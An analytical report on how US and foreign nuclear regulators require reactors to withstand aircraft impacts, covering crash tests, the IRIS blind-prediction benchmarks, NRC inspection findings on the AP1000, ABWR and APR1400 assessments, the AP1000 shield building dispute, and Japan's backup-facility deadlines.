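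Muto, Sugano and colleagues (1989), in *Full-Scale Aircraft Impact Test for Evaluation of Impact Force Part 2*, estimated the force in two ways, from the motion of the block and from sensors on the aircraft. The second estimate depended on $\alpha$. Riera's original formula had in effect assumed a value of 1, and other researchers had argued for 0.5, which would cut the force in the example above from 40 MN to 24 MN. The two estimates of the total push agreed when $\alpha$ was about 0.9. $\alpha$ is slightly less than 1 because some of the material, such as the fuel, scatters in other directions.

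The test also showed that earlier researchers had overestimated the strength of the fuselage by a factor of three or four. This error hardly affects the calculated impact force, because the force needed to crush the fuselage is a small part of the total. An analyst who knows the aircraft's speed and how its mass is distributed can predict the impact force fairly well without knowing much about how the aircraft crumples.

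Since Muto and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to fit this crash, the agreement in the total is not independent proof that the formula works for others. *Experimental research on impact loading characteristics by full-scale airplane impacting on concrete* (2018) adds evidence from a second full-scale test, in which a J-6, a Chinese fighter, crashed into another movable concrete target. The researchers again determined $\alpha$ from the crash. Both aircraft were fighters, which are smaller and denser than airliners, so applying the formula to airliners is still an extrapolation, though its basis in the conservation of momentum makes that easier to trust.

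The film of the 1988 crash, in which the aircraft disintegrates and the block looks almost unharmed, can mislead because the block was much thicker than an ordinary building wall and was free to slide. The engines dug in by at most 60 millimetres and the fuselage by 20. A block 25 times as heavy as the aircraft can take up only about 4 percent of the aircraft's energy by moving, so nearly all the rest must have gone into tearing the aircraft apart and scattering the pieces. This contradicts the conclusion of Von Riesemann and colleagues that most of the energy had gone into moving the block instead of damaging it. Sandia News' *Footage of 1988 rocket-sled test* explains that the test was not meant to show whether any particular structure would survive, and that it did not cover the effects of fire.

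### Missile tests and blind predictions

The Sandia test supports the calculation of the force. The evidence on whether engineers can predict what that force does to a wall is less reassuring, and some of it is not public. The Nuclear Energy Institute checked its failure limits against tests in which Sandia fired slugs of water at concrete, but the report on that comparison is for official use only. *Impact testing of a wall-floor-wall reinforced concrete structure* (Vepsä, Aatola and colleagues, 2015) describes reliable test data of this kind as "scarcely available in public".

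The best public evidence comes from VTT, Finland's technical research centre, and from a series of comparisons called IRIS under the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). VTT fired a hard missile weighing 47 kilograms at a reinforced concrete slab 250 millimetres thick, and did so three times to see whether the result would repeat. Orbovic, Benboudjema and colleagues (2011), in *IRIS_2010*, give the measurements:

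| Test | Impact speed (m/s) | Exit speed (m/s) | Concrete strength (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 135.9 | 33.8 | 60.5 |
| P2 | 134.9 | 45.8 | 56.0 |
| P3 | 136.5 | 35.8 | 58.3 |

All three missiles went through the concrete and left similar damage. The one with the lowest impact speed had the highest exit speed, presumably because it hit the weakest concrete. An 8 percent difference in strength would be expected to have such a large effect just above the perforation threshold.

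The organisers then asked engineers to predict the result without seeing it. The OECD NEA's *Improving Robustness Assessment Methodologies for Structures Impacted by Missiles (IRIS_2010)* (2011) describes the purpose as comparing computer codes and modelling approaches with data, to find effective ways of analysing a missile's impact on a nuclear plant. Of the 24 teams that simulated these tests, only seven predicted that the missile would get through the slab, and four came within 20 percent of the measured exit speed. The other 17 predicted that the slab would stop the missile, which had gone through in all three tests. This error is dangerous because a designer who made it would approve a wall that fails.

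The teams did not do well even when they knew the answer. To help them calibrate their models, the organisers had given them the results of a 1980s test at Meppen in Germany, in which a soft missile of about a tonne hit a wall 700 millimetres thick at 248 metres per second and bounced off. Yet for the wall's largest movement, the standard deviation of the 26 teams' calculations was bigger than the average. Some teams also failed a basic check that needs no knowledge of concrete, because their force curves did not add up to the missile's momentum.

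Most of the trouble with the hard missile came from how computer models handle broken concrete. Real concrete crumbles and gets out of the way, but the element that represents it in a model stays in place and keeps resisting unless the analyst tells the program when to delete it. One widely used program offers 14 criteria for deletion, and according to Orbovic and colleagues, none of them directly matches the physical damage. The analyst has to choose a value that can't be measured in a laboratory.

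The OECD NEA's *Improving Robustness Assessment Methodologies for Structures Impacted by Missiles (IRIS_2012)* (2014) calls the first outcome "not encouraging". For the second round, the organisers supplied better data on the concrete, and the teams already knew the test results. The exercise again included a bending test, in which VTT had fired a soft 50-kilogram missile at a thinner slab at 110 metres per second. Orbovic, Tarallo and colleagues (2013), in *IRIS_2012 Benchmark*, compare the two rounds. The scatter here is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average:

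| | 2010, blind | 2012, results known |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter in the slab's largest movement | 97% | 33% |
| Scatter in its permanent movement | 132% | 75% |
| Teams close to the measured largest movement | 2 | 12 |

In the punching test, the missile now went through in 15 of the 18 teams' simulations. This is an improvement, but it mostly shows that engineers can adjust a model to match a known result. Orbovic and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the results helped the teams tune their models, and that most teams did not give the main reason they improved. The blind round is closer to the real task, because a designer assessing a new building has no measured result to match.

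This weakens some parts of NEI 07-13 more than others. For engines punching through walls, analysts can use formulas fitted to engine tests, which avoids the deletion problem that spoiled most of the 2010 predictions. They rely on computer models to predict whether a containment or pool wall would collapse, and to assess buildings whose walls differ much from the ones behind the simplified rules. The scatter in the bending test suggests how uncertain those models' results may be. If competent teams differ by a third on how far a small slab moves, a 5 percent margin gives little assurance that a design would survive, though a design that passes by a factor of two probably would.

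Requiring two independent calculations would be an easy precaution. Five teams in the 2012 round also tried simplified models, some little more than a spreadsheet, and these predicted single quantities, such as the largest movement, about as well as the complex models did. Orbovic and colleagues recommend using both types. A simple model can't show where a wall will crack, but it would have revealed several of the worst errors in 2010.

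The NRC did not change its guidance in response. *Results of Periodic Review of Regulatory Guide (RG) 1.217* (Monninger, 2016) reported no technical or regulatory issues, on the grounds that the guide endorsed the latest revision of NEI 07-13, the industry's document. That does not show that NEI 07-13 was up to date with the research. The review does not mention IRIS, although a joint NRC and Sandia team had taken part in the second round. The staff may well have judged that the results did not affect the method, but they did not publish an argument for this.

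Shock has had the least public testing. The OECD NEA's *Improving Robustness Assessment Methodologies for Structures Impacted by MissileS* describes a third phase of the programme, which used three further impact tests to study how vibration spreads from the damaged wall into the rest of a structure. This is directly relevant to the distances at which analysts assume relays, pumps and valves fail.

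### Choosing protective features

If a design fails at some point of impact, the designer has to change it. The Nuclear Energy Institute prefers keeping the aircraft out, with stronger outer walls or other structures in the way. Next come changes inside the building, such as moving equipment out of the footprint, strengthening inner walls or adding fire barriers. Extra systems that reduce the work left to operators come last. Each choice has side effects:

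| Feature | What it does | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Thicker outer walls | Keep debris and fuel out of the building | Cost, and more weight for the building to carry in an earthquake |
| Separated equipment | Keeps one crash from disabling every means of cooling | More space, longer pipes and cables, more rooms to maintain |
| Buried buildings | Put equipment below the path of the aircraft | Excavation, groundwater, flooding, harder access for repairs |
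| Stronger fire barriers | Make the fire footprint smaller | Heavier doors and fewer openings for people and ventilation |
| Additional cooling systems | Replace equipment lost in the crash | More equipment to test, and possible new faults |

A thick wall protects everything behind it, including equipment the analyst forgot to list. But the plant then depends on a single structural calculation, of the kind on which the IRIS teams disagreed. Placing backup cooling equipment far from the first set makes the plant much less dependent on that calculation. As an invented example, suppose a wall has a 30 percent chance of failing in the crash. If all the cooling equipment is behind it, the chance of losing all cooling is also 30 percent. If a second set stands well outside the footprint and has a 5 percent chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing both is $0.30 \times 0.05$,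 or 1.5 percent, and the plant could still keep its core cool even if the designer had badly misjudged the wall.

For this reason the industry's order of preference seems questionable for cooling equipment, though not for the containment or the pool, which cannot be in two places. Separation also helps in ordinary fires and floods, and new designs already have several sets of safety equipment in separate fire areas. It is weakened by anything the sets share, such as a control room, a cable route or a source of cooling water. At a site with two reactors, one crash that damages a shared system can affect both.

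Analysts assume that debris does no physical damage below ground level, so a buried building needs little structural analysis. They still have to check for fire and for water draining down from above. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment in basements. A designer who puts pumps underground to protect them from aircraft therefore has to spend more on keeping them dry.

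New features can also fail in new ways. Some designs place heavy components above the structures they shield, so the analyst has to show that the shock would not bring them down. Others use walls made of steel plates filled with concrete, which work well only if the steel and concrete stay locked together as the wall bends. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns that existing experience may not cover features like these, and that designers may have to support their calculations with new experiments.

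## Checking compliance in actual reactor designs

An applicant for a new reactor sends the NRC a description of the features that protect the plant from an aircraft impact and explains how they meet the acceptance criteria. The applicant keeps the impact assessment in its own files rather than submitting it, and NRC inspectors go there to read it.

### What the NRC sees and what outsiders can challenge

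The description goes into the safety analysis report, the main technical document in an application. For a standard design, vendors call it the design control document. NRC staff review it with the rest of the application, but inspectors have little time to examine the calculations. In 2010 a team of nine, two from Sandia, spent five days on the assessment of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, according to the NRC's *AP1000 Pressurized Water Reactor Design Aircraft Impact Assessment Inspection* (2010). The NRC warns on its web page *Aircraft Impact Assessment (AIA) Inspections* that these inspections are limited and do not endorse an applicant's overall assessment.

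This arrangement keeps the damage drawings and the protected crash figures out of the licensing record. It also limits what opponents of a reactor can do. They can normally raise a specific objection, called a contention, in a licensing hearing, but the NRC does not accept contentions about whether an aircraft impact assessment is adequate. They have three other options:

- They can comment when the NRC proposes to certify a design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's answers to comments on the AP1000 run to more than 100 pages and cover individual letters, form letters and petitions.
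- They can petition the NRC to amend a certification or the aircraft impact rule.
- They can ask the NRC to take enforcement action against a company whose assessment they consider inadequate.

Commenting is probably the most useful option, because the NRC has to answer significant comments and a court can review the certification that follows. Courts rarely review a refusal to take enforcement action. Outsiders have to argue that an assessment is wrong without having read it, whichever option they choose.

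The description also governs later changes to the plant. An owner who alters a described feature must consider the effect on the original assessment and update the safety report to explain how the plant still meets the criteria. A company that departs from a certified design follows the change procedures in that design's certification rule. Engineers who modify the plant years later may never see the protected assessment, so they could remove a feature that the description omits without realising that it mattered.

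### Features missing from the description

Inspectors found omissions of this kind in four assessments of three designs. Two were for the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR). The South Texas Project prepared one for the reactors it hoped to build, and GE-Hitachi prepared the other to renew the design's certification. One of the remaining two was for the APR1400, designed by Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP).

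| Assessment | Inspection | What the description left out |
|---|---|---|
| ABWR, South Texas Project | May 2010 | The strength of some walls and doors, the thickness of the pool's steel liner, protection for cables |
| AP1000, Westinghouse | September–October 2010 | Three of the five walls counted on to resist the pressure of a fuel fire |
| ABWR, GE-Hitachi | September 2016 | Which wall needed strengthening, where a fire barrier was, how far away shielding buildings had to be |
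| APR1400, KHNP | July 2017 | The final source of cooling water, some cable routes, the reinforcement of some walls |

Some of these omissions could have changed what was built, although the NRC put the two violations from 2010 at Severity Level IV, its lowest level for a formal citation. GE-Hitachi, for example, relied on neighbouring buildings to shield part of the plant but didn't fix their positions in the design, so a future owner could have put them somewhere else. Jackson (2017), in *The GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy Advanced Boiling Water Reactor Aircraft Impact Assessment Inspection*, confirmed that the company had since added fixed dimensions.

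An incomplete description later misled some engineers working on the AP1000. For each design change, Westinghouse's engineers must state on a form whether the change affects the aircraft impact assessment. The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection of Westinghouse Electric Company* (2016) reports that some of them could not answer accurately. Westinghouse relied on one building to help keep the core cooled, but the description mentioned only the building's role in protecting the spent fuel pool and stopping fires.

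The same inspectors found that Westinghouse had added doors to correct a fire problem from 2010 but had not updated the drawings used in the assessment. The damage maps therefore omitted several areas that fire could reach. The NRC classed both findings as minor because the plants were still under construction and no harm had resulted. It found no fault with the design changes it sampled, so the control process was working overall, though it contained some wrong information.

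### Errors in the analysis

Other mistakes affected the predicted damage. Damage that stops at a convenient place is a warning sign for a reviewer. In one AP1000 scenario, Westinghouse assumed that the impact would break a door but ended its fire map there. The NRC's inspectors pointed out that the space beyond the door was open at the top and would draw the fire in like a chimney. In other scenarios, Westinghouse assumed that barriers rated for one or two hours would stop the fire, although NEI 07-13, the industry's standard method, requires a three-hour rating. It also assumed, without justification, that a tank and some machinery would block debris.

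The South Texas Project misapplied the rule that lets two weaker fire barriers replace one strong one. It placed the doors too close together for the pressure to fall between them, according to the NRC's *South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company Aircraft Impact Assessment Inspection* (2010). Its analysts also stopped calculating the damage to an important wall too early to show whether the wall could still hold back a fire.

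A reviewer can also trace everything a pump needs to run. KHNP had checked that its cooling pumps would survive, but the pumps also need their rooms cooled, and KHNP had named the wrong system for this and never assessed the right one. In KEPCO/KHNP's *Reply to a Notice of Violation (NOV)* (2017), the company explained that it and its consultants had communicated poorly and that none of their review meetings had caught the error. KHNP had also named the wrong control station for four impact scenarios.

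KHNP's third mistake concerned the allowance for ageing concrete, which NEI 07-13 adds to the strength at 28 days. The NRC found that KHNP had started from the strength at 91 days and then added the same allowance, counting some of the hardening twice. Suppose concrete reaches 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi) at 28 days and 5,500 at 91. With a 20 percent allowance, the correct figure is

$$5{,}000 \times 1.2 = 6{,}000 \text{ psi,}$$

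but starting from the later test gives

$$5{,}500 \times 1.2 = 6{,}600 \text{ psi,}$$

which is 10 percent too high. KEPCO/KHNP replied that the figures were real 28-day results from earlier plants, and that its mistake was failing to document this. It then wrote the 28-day strength into the design as a requirement. That settles the matter whichever account is right, because a builder now has to achieve the strength that the analysts assumed.

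### Why earlier checks missed the errors

Before its inspection, Westinghouse arranged an independent peer review involving the Electric Power Research Institute and assessed itself using the NRC's own inspection procedure. In its *Reply to Notice of Violation Cited in NRC Inspection Report* (2010), it blamed the remaining errors on misreading guidance that nobody had applied before. KHNP gave a similar reason for its incomplete description seven years later, but the excuse was weaker by then because the public reports on South Texas and the AP1000 already showed that the NRC expected more detail.

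The NRC told Westinghouse and the South Texas Project to look for similar errors in the parts that inspectors had not read. Errors in the parts they did read suggest that there are more elsewhere. The notice to Westinghouse listed seven deficiencies. If, hypothetically, the inspectors had read a third of the assessment and errors were spread evenly, the rest would contain about fourteen more. The true number would probably be lower, because inspectors concentrate on the most difficult parts.

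Westinghouse did its own search and found one more case, in which four further walls had to resist fire pressure. The description had listed two such walls and now needed to list nine. Westinghouse concluded that the problems were isolated and that its process was sound, but the NRC's next visit gave reason to doubt this.

### The redesign of the AP1000 shield building

The AP1000 has a steel containment vessel inside a separate shield building. The shield building protects the vessel from outside impacts and holds a large water tank on its roof. In an accident, the water runs down over the vessel and air flows past it, carrying heat away without pumps. If the shield building failed, the plant could lose both its outer protection and this means of cooling.

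Westinghouse applied in May 2007 to amend its certified AP1000 design, according to the NRC's *AP1000 Design Certification Amendment* (2011). Much of the new shield building wall consisted of two steel plates joined by steel ties, with concrete between them. Nuclear engineers had little experience with this kind of wall on such a scale.

On 15 October 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Westinghouse that it would have to modify the building. The NRC said the company had not shown that the building could do its job under design-basis loads, such as earthquakes. It cited the ordinary regulations on structural quality and natural hazards, not the aircraft impact rule. In a press release about the decision, Michael Johnson, who headed the NRC's Office of New Reactors, said his staff had been raising questions about the building since October 2008. Those questions began eight months before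 the NRC published the aircraft impact rule.

Aircraft had nevertheless influenced the design. Ed Cummins, Westinghouse's vice president for regulatory affairs, said in Electricity Forum's *Westinghouse plant design rejected* that the company had designed the wall to withstand an airliner, and that this change had led the NRC's staff to question the wall's resistance to natural hazards. Consistent with his account, one of Westinghouse's studies of an aircraft hitting the building is from January 2007, three months before the commissioners ordered the rulemaking.

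Most likely, Westinghouse expected an aircraft requirement and chose an unfamiliar kind of wall partly to meet it, and the NRC then found that Westinghouse had not adequately shown the wall could withstand earthquakes. The aircraft requirement therefore contributed to the redesign, but a wall of ordinary reinforced concrete might have met it with less trouble. Westinghouse also had a commercial reason to favor steel modules, since workers can make them in a factory.

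Westinghouse substantially revised the design, adding ties, thickening the steel plates, redesigning the roof, and strengthening the joints between the new wall and the conventional concrete.

### John Ma's dissent

John Ma, a senior structural engineer at the NRC, refused to endorse the agency's approval of the redesigned AP1000 shield building. In *Dissenting View on the AP1000 Shield Building Safety Evaluation Report* (Ma, 2010), he accepted most of the changes but objected to one of the two kinds of wall module, the one with fewer ties, which made up about 60 percent of the wall.

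Ma's main concern was brittleness. A ductile wall absorbs energy by bending while it keeps carrying its load, but a brittle one breaks with little warning. In a test that pushed across the thickness of the wall, a sample of the disputed module failed in a brittle way before the test was complete. Ma wrote that the test was meant to show whether the ties were close enough together. Two outside experts hired by the NRC had agreed with him that Westinghouse should redesign the module, but the company kept it.

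Ma also argued that the module did not meet the American Concrete Institute's code for nuclear structures, which the NRC used as the basis for reviewing other reinforced concrete buildings. He distrusted the computer models that Westinghouse had used to make up for the test results. He wrote that a design method is proven only if it comes from tests or tests support it.

Thomas Bergman, the director responsible for the NRC's safety evaluation, answered each point in the file containing Ma's dissent:

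- The brittle module was in places where Westinghouse expected lower loads. In the earthquake that the plant must withstand, the wall would spring back undamaged, so its behaviour at breaking point would not matter.
- In a calculation with about three times the load of that earthquake, the ductile parts of the wall gave way first and limited the force on the brittle parts, much as a fuse protects a circuit.
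- The concrete code was guidance, not law, and its authors had not written it for walls made of steel plates and concrete. Westinghouse could use other evidence.
- Westinghouse had compared its computer models with tests, and the calculated margins were large enough to allow for considerable error.

Bergman acknowledged that Ma and his colleagues had made the building safer and that the further changes Ma wanted would make it stronger still, but he did not think the regulations required those changes.

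This is a good answer on earthquakes, if the calculated margins are right. It is less convincing for an aircraft crash, which can push part of a wall well beyond the point where it springs back, so that ductility matters a great deal. On the crash, Bergman cited Westinghouse's finding that the aircraft would not break through the disputed part of the wall, but that finding came from a computer model that soon ran into difficulties.

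### The aircraft model

A crash model calculates the damage to each small element of the wall in a series of very short time steps. If the model is sound, its answer approaches a fixed value as the elements and steps get smaller. If the predicted dent is 40 centimetres with large elements, then 50, 54 and 55 as they shrink, the analyst can be fairly confident that the model's answer is about 55. If the predictions are 40, 50, 65 and 90, none of them is reliable.

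Westinghouse staff had warned that, for this reason, the crash results might not be cautious enough. The company closed the matter after consulting a review panel and testing a simplified section of wall. In May 2011 NRC inspectors found that the company had tried too narrow a range of time steps and could not connect the simplified tests to the model in the assessment. Some combinations of element size and time step had produced unstable results. The NRC's *AP1000 Pressurized Water Reactor Design Followup Inspection of the Aircraft Impact Assessment* (2011) cites Westinghouse for a second violation.

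Westinghouse then ran a much wider set of calculations. These predicted more deformation than before, but the steel still stretched less than the failure limits in NEI 07-13, and the simulated aircraft did not break through. The NRC accepted that the original conclusion stood.

Bergman had therefore relied in 2010 on a result that was not properly established until August 2011. Ma was right to press for better evidence from the models, although his objections in 2010 were mainly about earthquakes and other design-basis events. But Westinghouse had also compared the software with an experiment in which a crushable missile hit panels of steel and concrete, and the inspectors found that the results agreed reasonably well.

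In a formal complaint in the NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2012-002*, Ma called the building unsafe and the conclusion that an aircraft would not penetrate it "illogical". He wanted a thicker, more ductile wall and a new connection between the roof and the tank. The case went to a review panel and then to an appeal, but the NRC did not require the redesign. Two AP1000s now operate at Vogtle in Georgia.

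### Delay and cost at Vogtle and V.C. Summer

Vogtle and South Carolina's V.C. Summer, the first US projects to start building AP1000s, both needed the amended certification. Power Magazine reported in 2009 that the NRC was due to finish its review by December 2010. In October 2009, Shaw Group, Westinghouse's construction partner, said it expected no delay, according to ENR's *AP1000 Reactor Design Issues Concern NRC*. The NRC published the certification on 30 December 2011, about a year after the review was due to finish.

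The aircraft impact rule cannot account for the whole year, because in 2011 Westinghouse was also correcting errors in its calculations of containment pressure. The NRC had also found that some of Westinghouse's structural calculations did not combine the effects of heat and earthquakes. World Nuclear News' *AP1000 concerns for NRC* reported that the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety was satisfied with the design's resistance to an airliner impact while the agency was still waiting for other information from Westinghouse.

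The nuclear advocate Rod Adams puts more of the blame on the rule. He points out in Atomic Insights' *NRC's imposition of Aircraft Impact rule played a major role in Vogtle* that Georgia's utility regulator approved the Vogtle project in March 2009, three months before the NRC published the rule. After the owners of V.C. Summer abandoned it in 2017, he wrote in Atomic Insights' *Tragic day in South Carolina as 5,000 people lose their jobs* that they had based their costs and schedule on the earlier certified design, which then needed three more revisions and a new shield building.

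The complaint about timing has some merit. The 2007 proposal would have left existing certifications alone, so the utilities could reasonably have expected the certified AP1000 to be exempt. But Westinghouse was already designing for aircraft impact in 2007, before the utilities got their approvals. Adams concedes that it is difficult to calculate precisely how much time was lost.

The rule's cost is just as hard to separate from other costs. Contractors at both sites claimed money from the owners for the shield building redesign, but combined this with claims for late licences and other design changes. Much of the trouble also came after certification, including badly made modules, changes of contractor and Westinghouse's bankruptcy in 2017. The rule may well have cost a great deal through the shield building, because a year's delay on a project of this size is expensive. But the evidence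 does not support blaming it for most of the overruns at Vogtle or for the failure of V.C. Summer.

### A design that needed fewer changes

For the APR1400, KHNP used strength data from the concrete in nuclear plants it had already built in South Korea. The design also placed emergency generators in separate locations, which made it less likely that one crash would disable them all.

After the 2017 inspection, KHNP expected to protect the neglected cooling system by adding reinforcement or steel plates to certain walls, without thickening the concrete. It also considered moving one cooler. Most of the other corrections were to documents. KHNP had finished all the corrections by December, five months after the inspection, according to KEPCO/KHNP's *Supplemental Reply to a Notice of Violation (NOV)* (2017). GE-Hitachi's corrections to the ABWR were also modest. It added a second layer of reinforcing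 bars along the top of the pool wall to reduce the strain on the liner.

The difference suggests that the rule is much easier to meet with familiar construction and well-separated equipment than with a new kind of wall that serves several functions. This compares only a few designs, and it may understate the changes to the APR1400, because the violation reports cover corrections made after an inspection, and designers may already have strengthened walls or moved equipment during the assessment.

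### What the public record cannot show

The public record shows that GE-Hitachi corrected its description, but not how close the pool liner came to failing. The company told inspectors that using smaller elements in its model would tend to make the wall absorb more energy, reducing some of the forces. Jackson reports that after discussing the results, the inspectors accepted that a finer model would not change the conclusion. They may have been right, but smaller elements and time steps had increased the predicted deformation of the AP1000, and outsiders do not have the figures to compare the two cases.

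The public reports also cannot be used to rank the designs. A plant whose assessment has seven deficiencies may be stronger than one whose assessment has three, because the number of deficiencies found depends partly on what the inspectors chose to read. The AP1000 inspectors reviewed all seven worst-case fire scenarios for one building, but only a sample of the structural analyses.

The public can also learn about disagreements late. In October 2017, the NRC asked Westinghouse to check Ma's 2012 complaint for trade secrets. The company replied in July 2018, enclosing a public version without the passages it wanted withheld. By then V.C. Summer had been abandoned and Vogtle was well into construction, so the complaint was of little use to anyone who might have commented on the design.

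The NRC could publish more without showing an attacker where a plant is weakest. For each design, it could report how many impact scenarios the applicant analysed, how many the inspectors checked, and whether anyone independently repeated the main calculations.

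## How other countries wrote the same requirement

Like the NRC, regulators in Europe, Canada and Japan had to decide which aircraft to assume in a deliberate crash, how to classify the event, which plants to cover and what must survive. Some already had aircraft requirements written for accidental crashes.

### The military-jet load case

According to guidance from FANC, Belgium's nuclear regulator, designers began to allow for aircraft crashes in the late 1970s, after a series of crashes by military aircraft. For plants that already existed, periodic safety reviews had to cover the consequences of a crash.

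According to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear policy, accident statistics for aircraft from American airbases made a military crash seem more likely in Germany than in France. In 1981 Germany's Reactor Safety Commission set a standard load based on an F-4 Phantom fighter hitting the building at 215 metres per second. Sandia used the same type of aircraft and the same speed in its 1988 test.

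German regulators therefore used accident frequencies to choose the aircraft, but a designer then had to assume the crash, however rare it was. The fighter is a much smaller threat than an airliner. The Phantom in the Sandia test weighed 19 tonnes, which gives a kinetic energy of

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 19{,}000 \times 215^2 \approx 0.44 \text{ billion joules.}$$

The aircraft that hit the Pentagon had about five times as much energy as the fighter in the test, and the larger airliner that one commenter proposed to the NRC would have had 14 times as much. That airliner would also have carried about 30 tonnes of fuel, while the fighter carried 4.8 tonnes of water in place of fuel. A fighter concentrates its force on a small area, so a wall built to stop one may do fairly well against an airliner's engine, but it offers less assurance against the total force of an airliner's impact or the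 fire afterwards.

The design basis of the EPR, a large reactor that French and German companies designed in the 1990s, came to include a fighter crash. *Europe's new nuclear reactors will not be 9/11-proof* (Edwards, 2006) reported on a leaked document about the reactor's resistance to aircraft. The French utility EDF said that the EPR could resist an accidental crash by a five-tonne fighter, but it only extrapolated from that to an airliner crash. Global Chance complained that France authorised its first EPR, at Flamanville, without discussing new requirements for malicious acts.

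France's regulator treated accidents and attacks differently, and a critical 2012 review on the website Ecocide Alert calls the two approaches "poles apart". The regulator considered an accidental airliner crash too infrequent to be credible but accepted that a light business jet might hit a plant by accident. It did not apply the same statistics to an attacker looking for a plant's weak points.

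### Airliners in new European designs

*Safety of new NPP designs* (2013), a report by the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), sets out what its members expect from new reactors, including a common position on the intentional crash of a commercial airliner. The report is not a law, and each country still has to write its own requirement. It describes the crash by curves of force against time, like the protected curve in the US guidance, and doesn't name an aircraft.

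WENRA expects more of a design than the NRC does. The crash "should not lead to core melt" and should have only a minor radiological impact. The plant must be able to shut down the reactor, keep both the core and the spent fuel cool, and confine radioactive material. Nine combinations of surviving safety functions satisfy the NRC rule, but only four of them keep both the core and the spent fuel cool.

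The rules of analysis are closer to the American ones. Designers may use realistic material strengths and need not assume that unrelated equipment fails at the same time. But WENRA adds two demands that would fix weaknesses in the US approach:

- Designers must vary their assumptions to confirm that a slightly worse crash would not have a much worse outcome. A wall that passes by 5 percent would probably not survive this check.
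- Buildings that contain nuclear fuel or key safety equipment should keep aircraft fuel out. The US method allows burning fuel to enter and then checks whether enough equipment survives elsewhere.

Finland treats a small aircraft crash as an accident and a large aircraft crash as an intentional act. A presentation published by Energiforsk (2022), a Swedish energy research organisation, summarises these rules and cites YVL A.11, Finland's guide on nuclear security. Designers treat the small aircraft crash much like a US design-basis event, with the normal failure criteria and a dose limit of 5 millisieverts a year, about twice the average natural background. Because the large aircraft crash is considered intentional, it is a "design extension condition", the European term for an event beyond the design basis, and designers don't have to assume any failures that the crash did not cause.

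Finland also sets a dose limit for the impact of the large aircraft, which suggests that a regulator can limit the dose and still allow the more lenient analysis. US industry groups had argued that such a limit would imply that the impact was a design-basis event.

Canada's regulator similarly divides malicious acts into design-basis threats, which are credible, and beyond-design-basis threats, which are more severe but unlikely. Designers of new plants must consider both. Because both are security categories, an attack that guards could not stop can still belong to one, unlike in the United States.

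Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation did not extend its main guide on aircraft from accidental crashes to malicious ones until the guide's second issue, ONR (2024). The guide, which is written for inspectors, is scheduled for its next major review in May 2029.

### Japan's backup facilities

Japan took a different approach and applied it to operating plants, which the NRC had declined to do. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011, Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The purpose clause of Japan's reactor law directs regulators to take terrorism into account (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material, Nuclear Fuel Material*, 1957), so the NRA had a clearer mandate than the NRC.

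Under the standards that took effect in July 2013, each plant needs a "specialized safety facility". Article 42 of the NRA's rules sets three conditions, as quoted in the NRA secretariat's *Procedures When a Specialized Safety Facility Misses the Legal Deadline* (2019):

- A deliberate crash of a large aircraft into the reactor building, or another act of terrorism, must not be liable to disable the facility.
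- The facility must have the equipment needed to prevent the containment from failing.
- It must remain usable after the attack until help arrives from outside the plant.

The rule lets an owner build the facility far enough from the reactor building that one crash would not destroy both, for example at least 100 metres away, or put it in a building that can withstand the impact. The facility has its own control room, pumps and water supply. If an aircraft destroys the main control room, the crew can use the facility to lower the pressure in the reactor, inject water, and release gas from the containment through filters that trap much of the radioactivity. The rule does not require the reactor building to keep the aircraft out.

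This applies the principle of separated equipment to an existing plant. The owner doesn't have to thicken the walls of a finished reactor building, which would be extremely difficult. But the facility mainly protects the containment, so the core may already have melted by the time the facility is needed. Article 42 also does not mention the spent fuel pool, which the US and WENRA requirements both cover.

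### Reactors stopped for missing the deadline

The NRA first gave owners until July 2018 to build the backup facility. Its reviews of the main plants took longer than expected, and owners could not design the facility until they knew the main plant's final design. In January 2016 the NRA reset the five-year period to start when it approved each plant's detailed design and construction plan.

Even so, the work ran late. Some owners had to remove a hill or dig a tunnel for construction vehicles, according to The Jakarta Post (2019). When they asked for more time in April 2019, the NRA refused. According to *The Grace Period for "Anti-Terrorism Facilities"*, a campaigner's history of the deadline (Sakagami, 2026), the NRA reasoned that no disaster or economic change had occurred in the meantime, and that if deadlines kept slipping, it could no longer impose new requirements on existing plants.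 The Japan Times (2019) supported the decision in an editorial.

In June 2019 the NRA set out how it would enforce the deadline. If a facility had not passed inspection six weeks before the deadline, the NRA would start the legal process against its owner. One week before the deadline, it would order the reactor to stop, and the reactor would have to stay in cold shutdown until the facility passed. Kyushu Electric then told the NRA that it would voluntarily shut down the two reactors at its Sendai plant in south-western Japan, so no order was necessary.

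Sendai 1 reached its deadline on 17 March 2020 and Sendai 2 on 21 May. They were out of service for about eight and seven months respectively after those dates, according to a list of all the reactors in the NRA secretariat's *Draft Amendment and Public Consultation* (2026). Of the twelve reactors that now have the facility, only Oi 4 met its deadline, by two weeks. Nine others had already restarted under the new standards and were kept shut for three to nine months because they missed theirs. The remaining two, Takahama 1 and 2, had not yet restarted when their deadlines passed.

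The owners and the NRA shared the blame. At Sendai 1, the NRA's reviews took up more than half of the five years. Kyushu Electric applied for the first approval nine months after the period began. The NRA spent one year and three months on that application and another year and eight months on the detailed design, finishing in February 2019, only 13 months before the deadline.

The shutdowns greatly reduced the owners' electricity output. Sendai 1 has a capacity of 890 megawatts, so eight months at full power would have produced about 5.2 billion kilowatt-hours. The actual loss was smaller to the extent that routine inspections would have stopped the reactor anyway. The NRA took operating reactors out of service until they had protection against an aircraft attack, which the NRC never tried to do.

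### The 2026 extension

In 2025 the owners asked for three more years at every plant. The NRA refused in February 2026 because nothing outside the owners' control had caused the delays, according to FoE Japan's *Draft Questions for the NRA Secretariat* (2026). Six weeks later it agreed to count the five-year deadline from a later date, the final inspection that allows the main plant to operate. FoE Japan called the two decisions contradictory.

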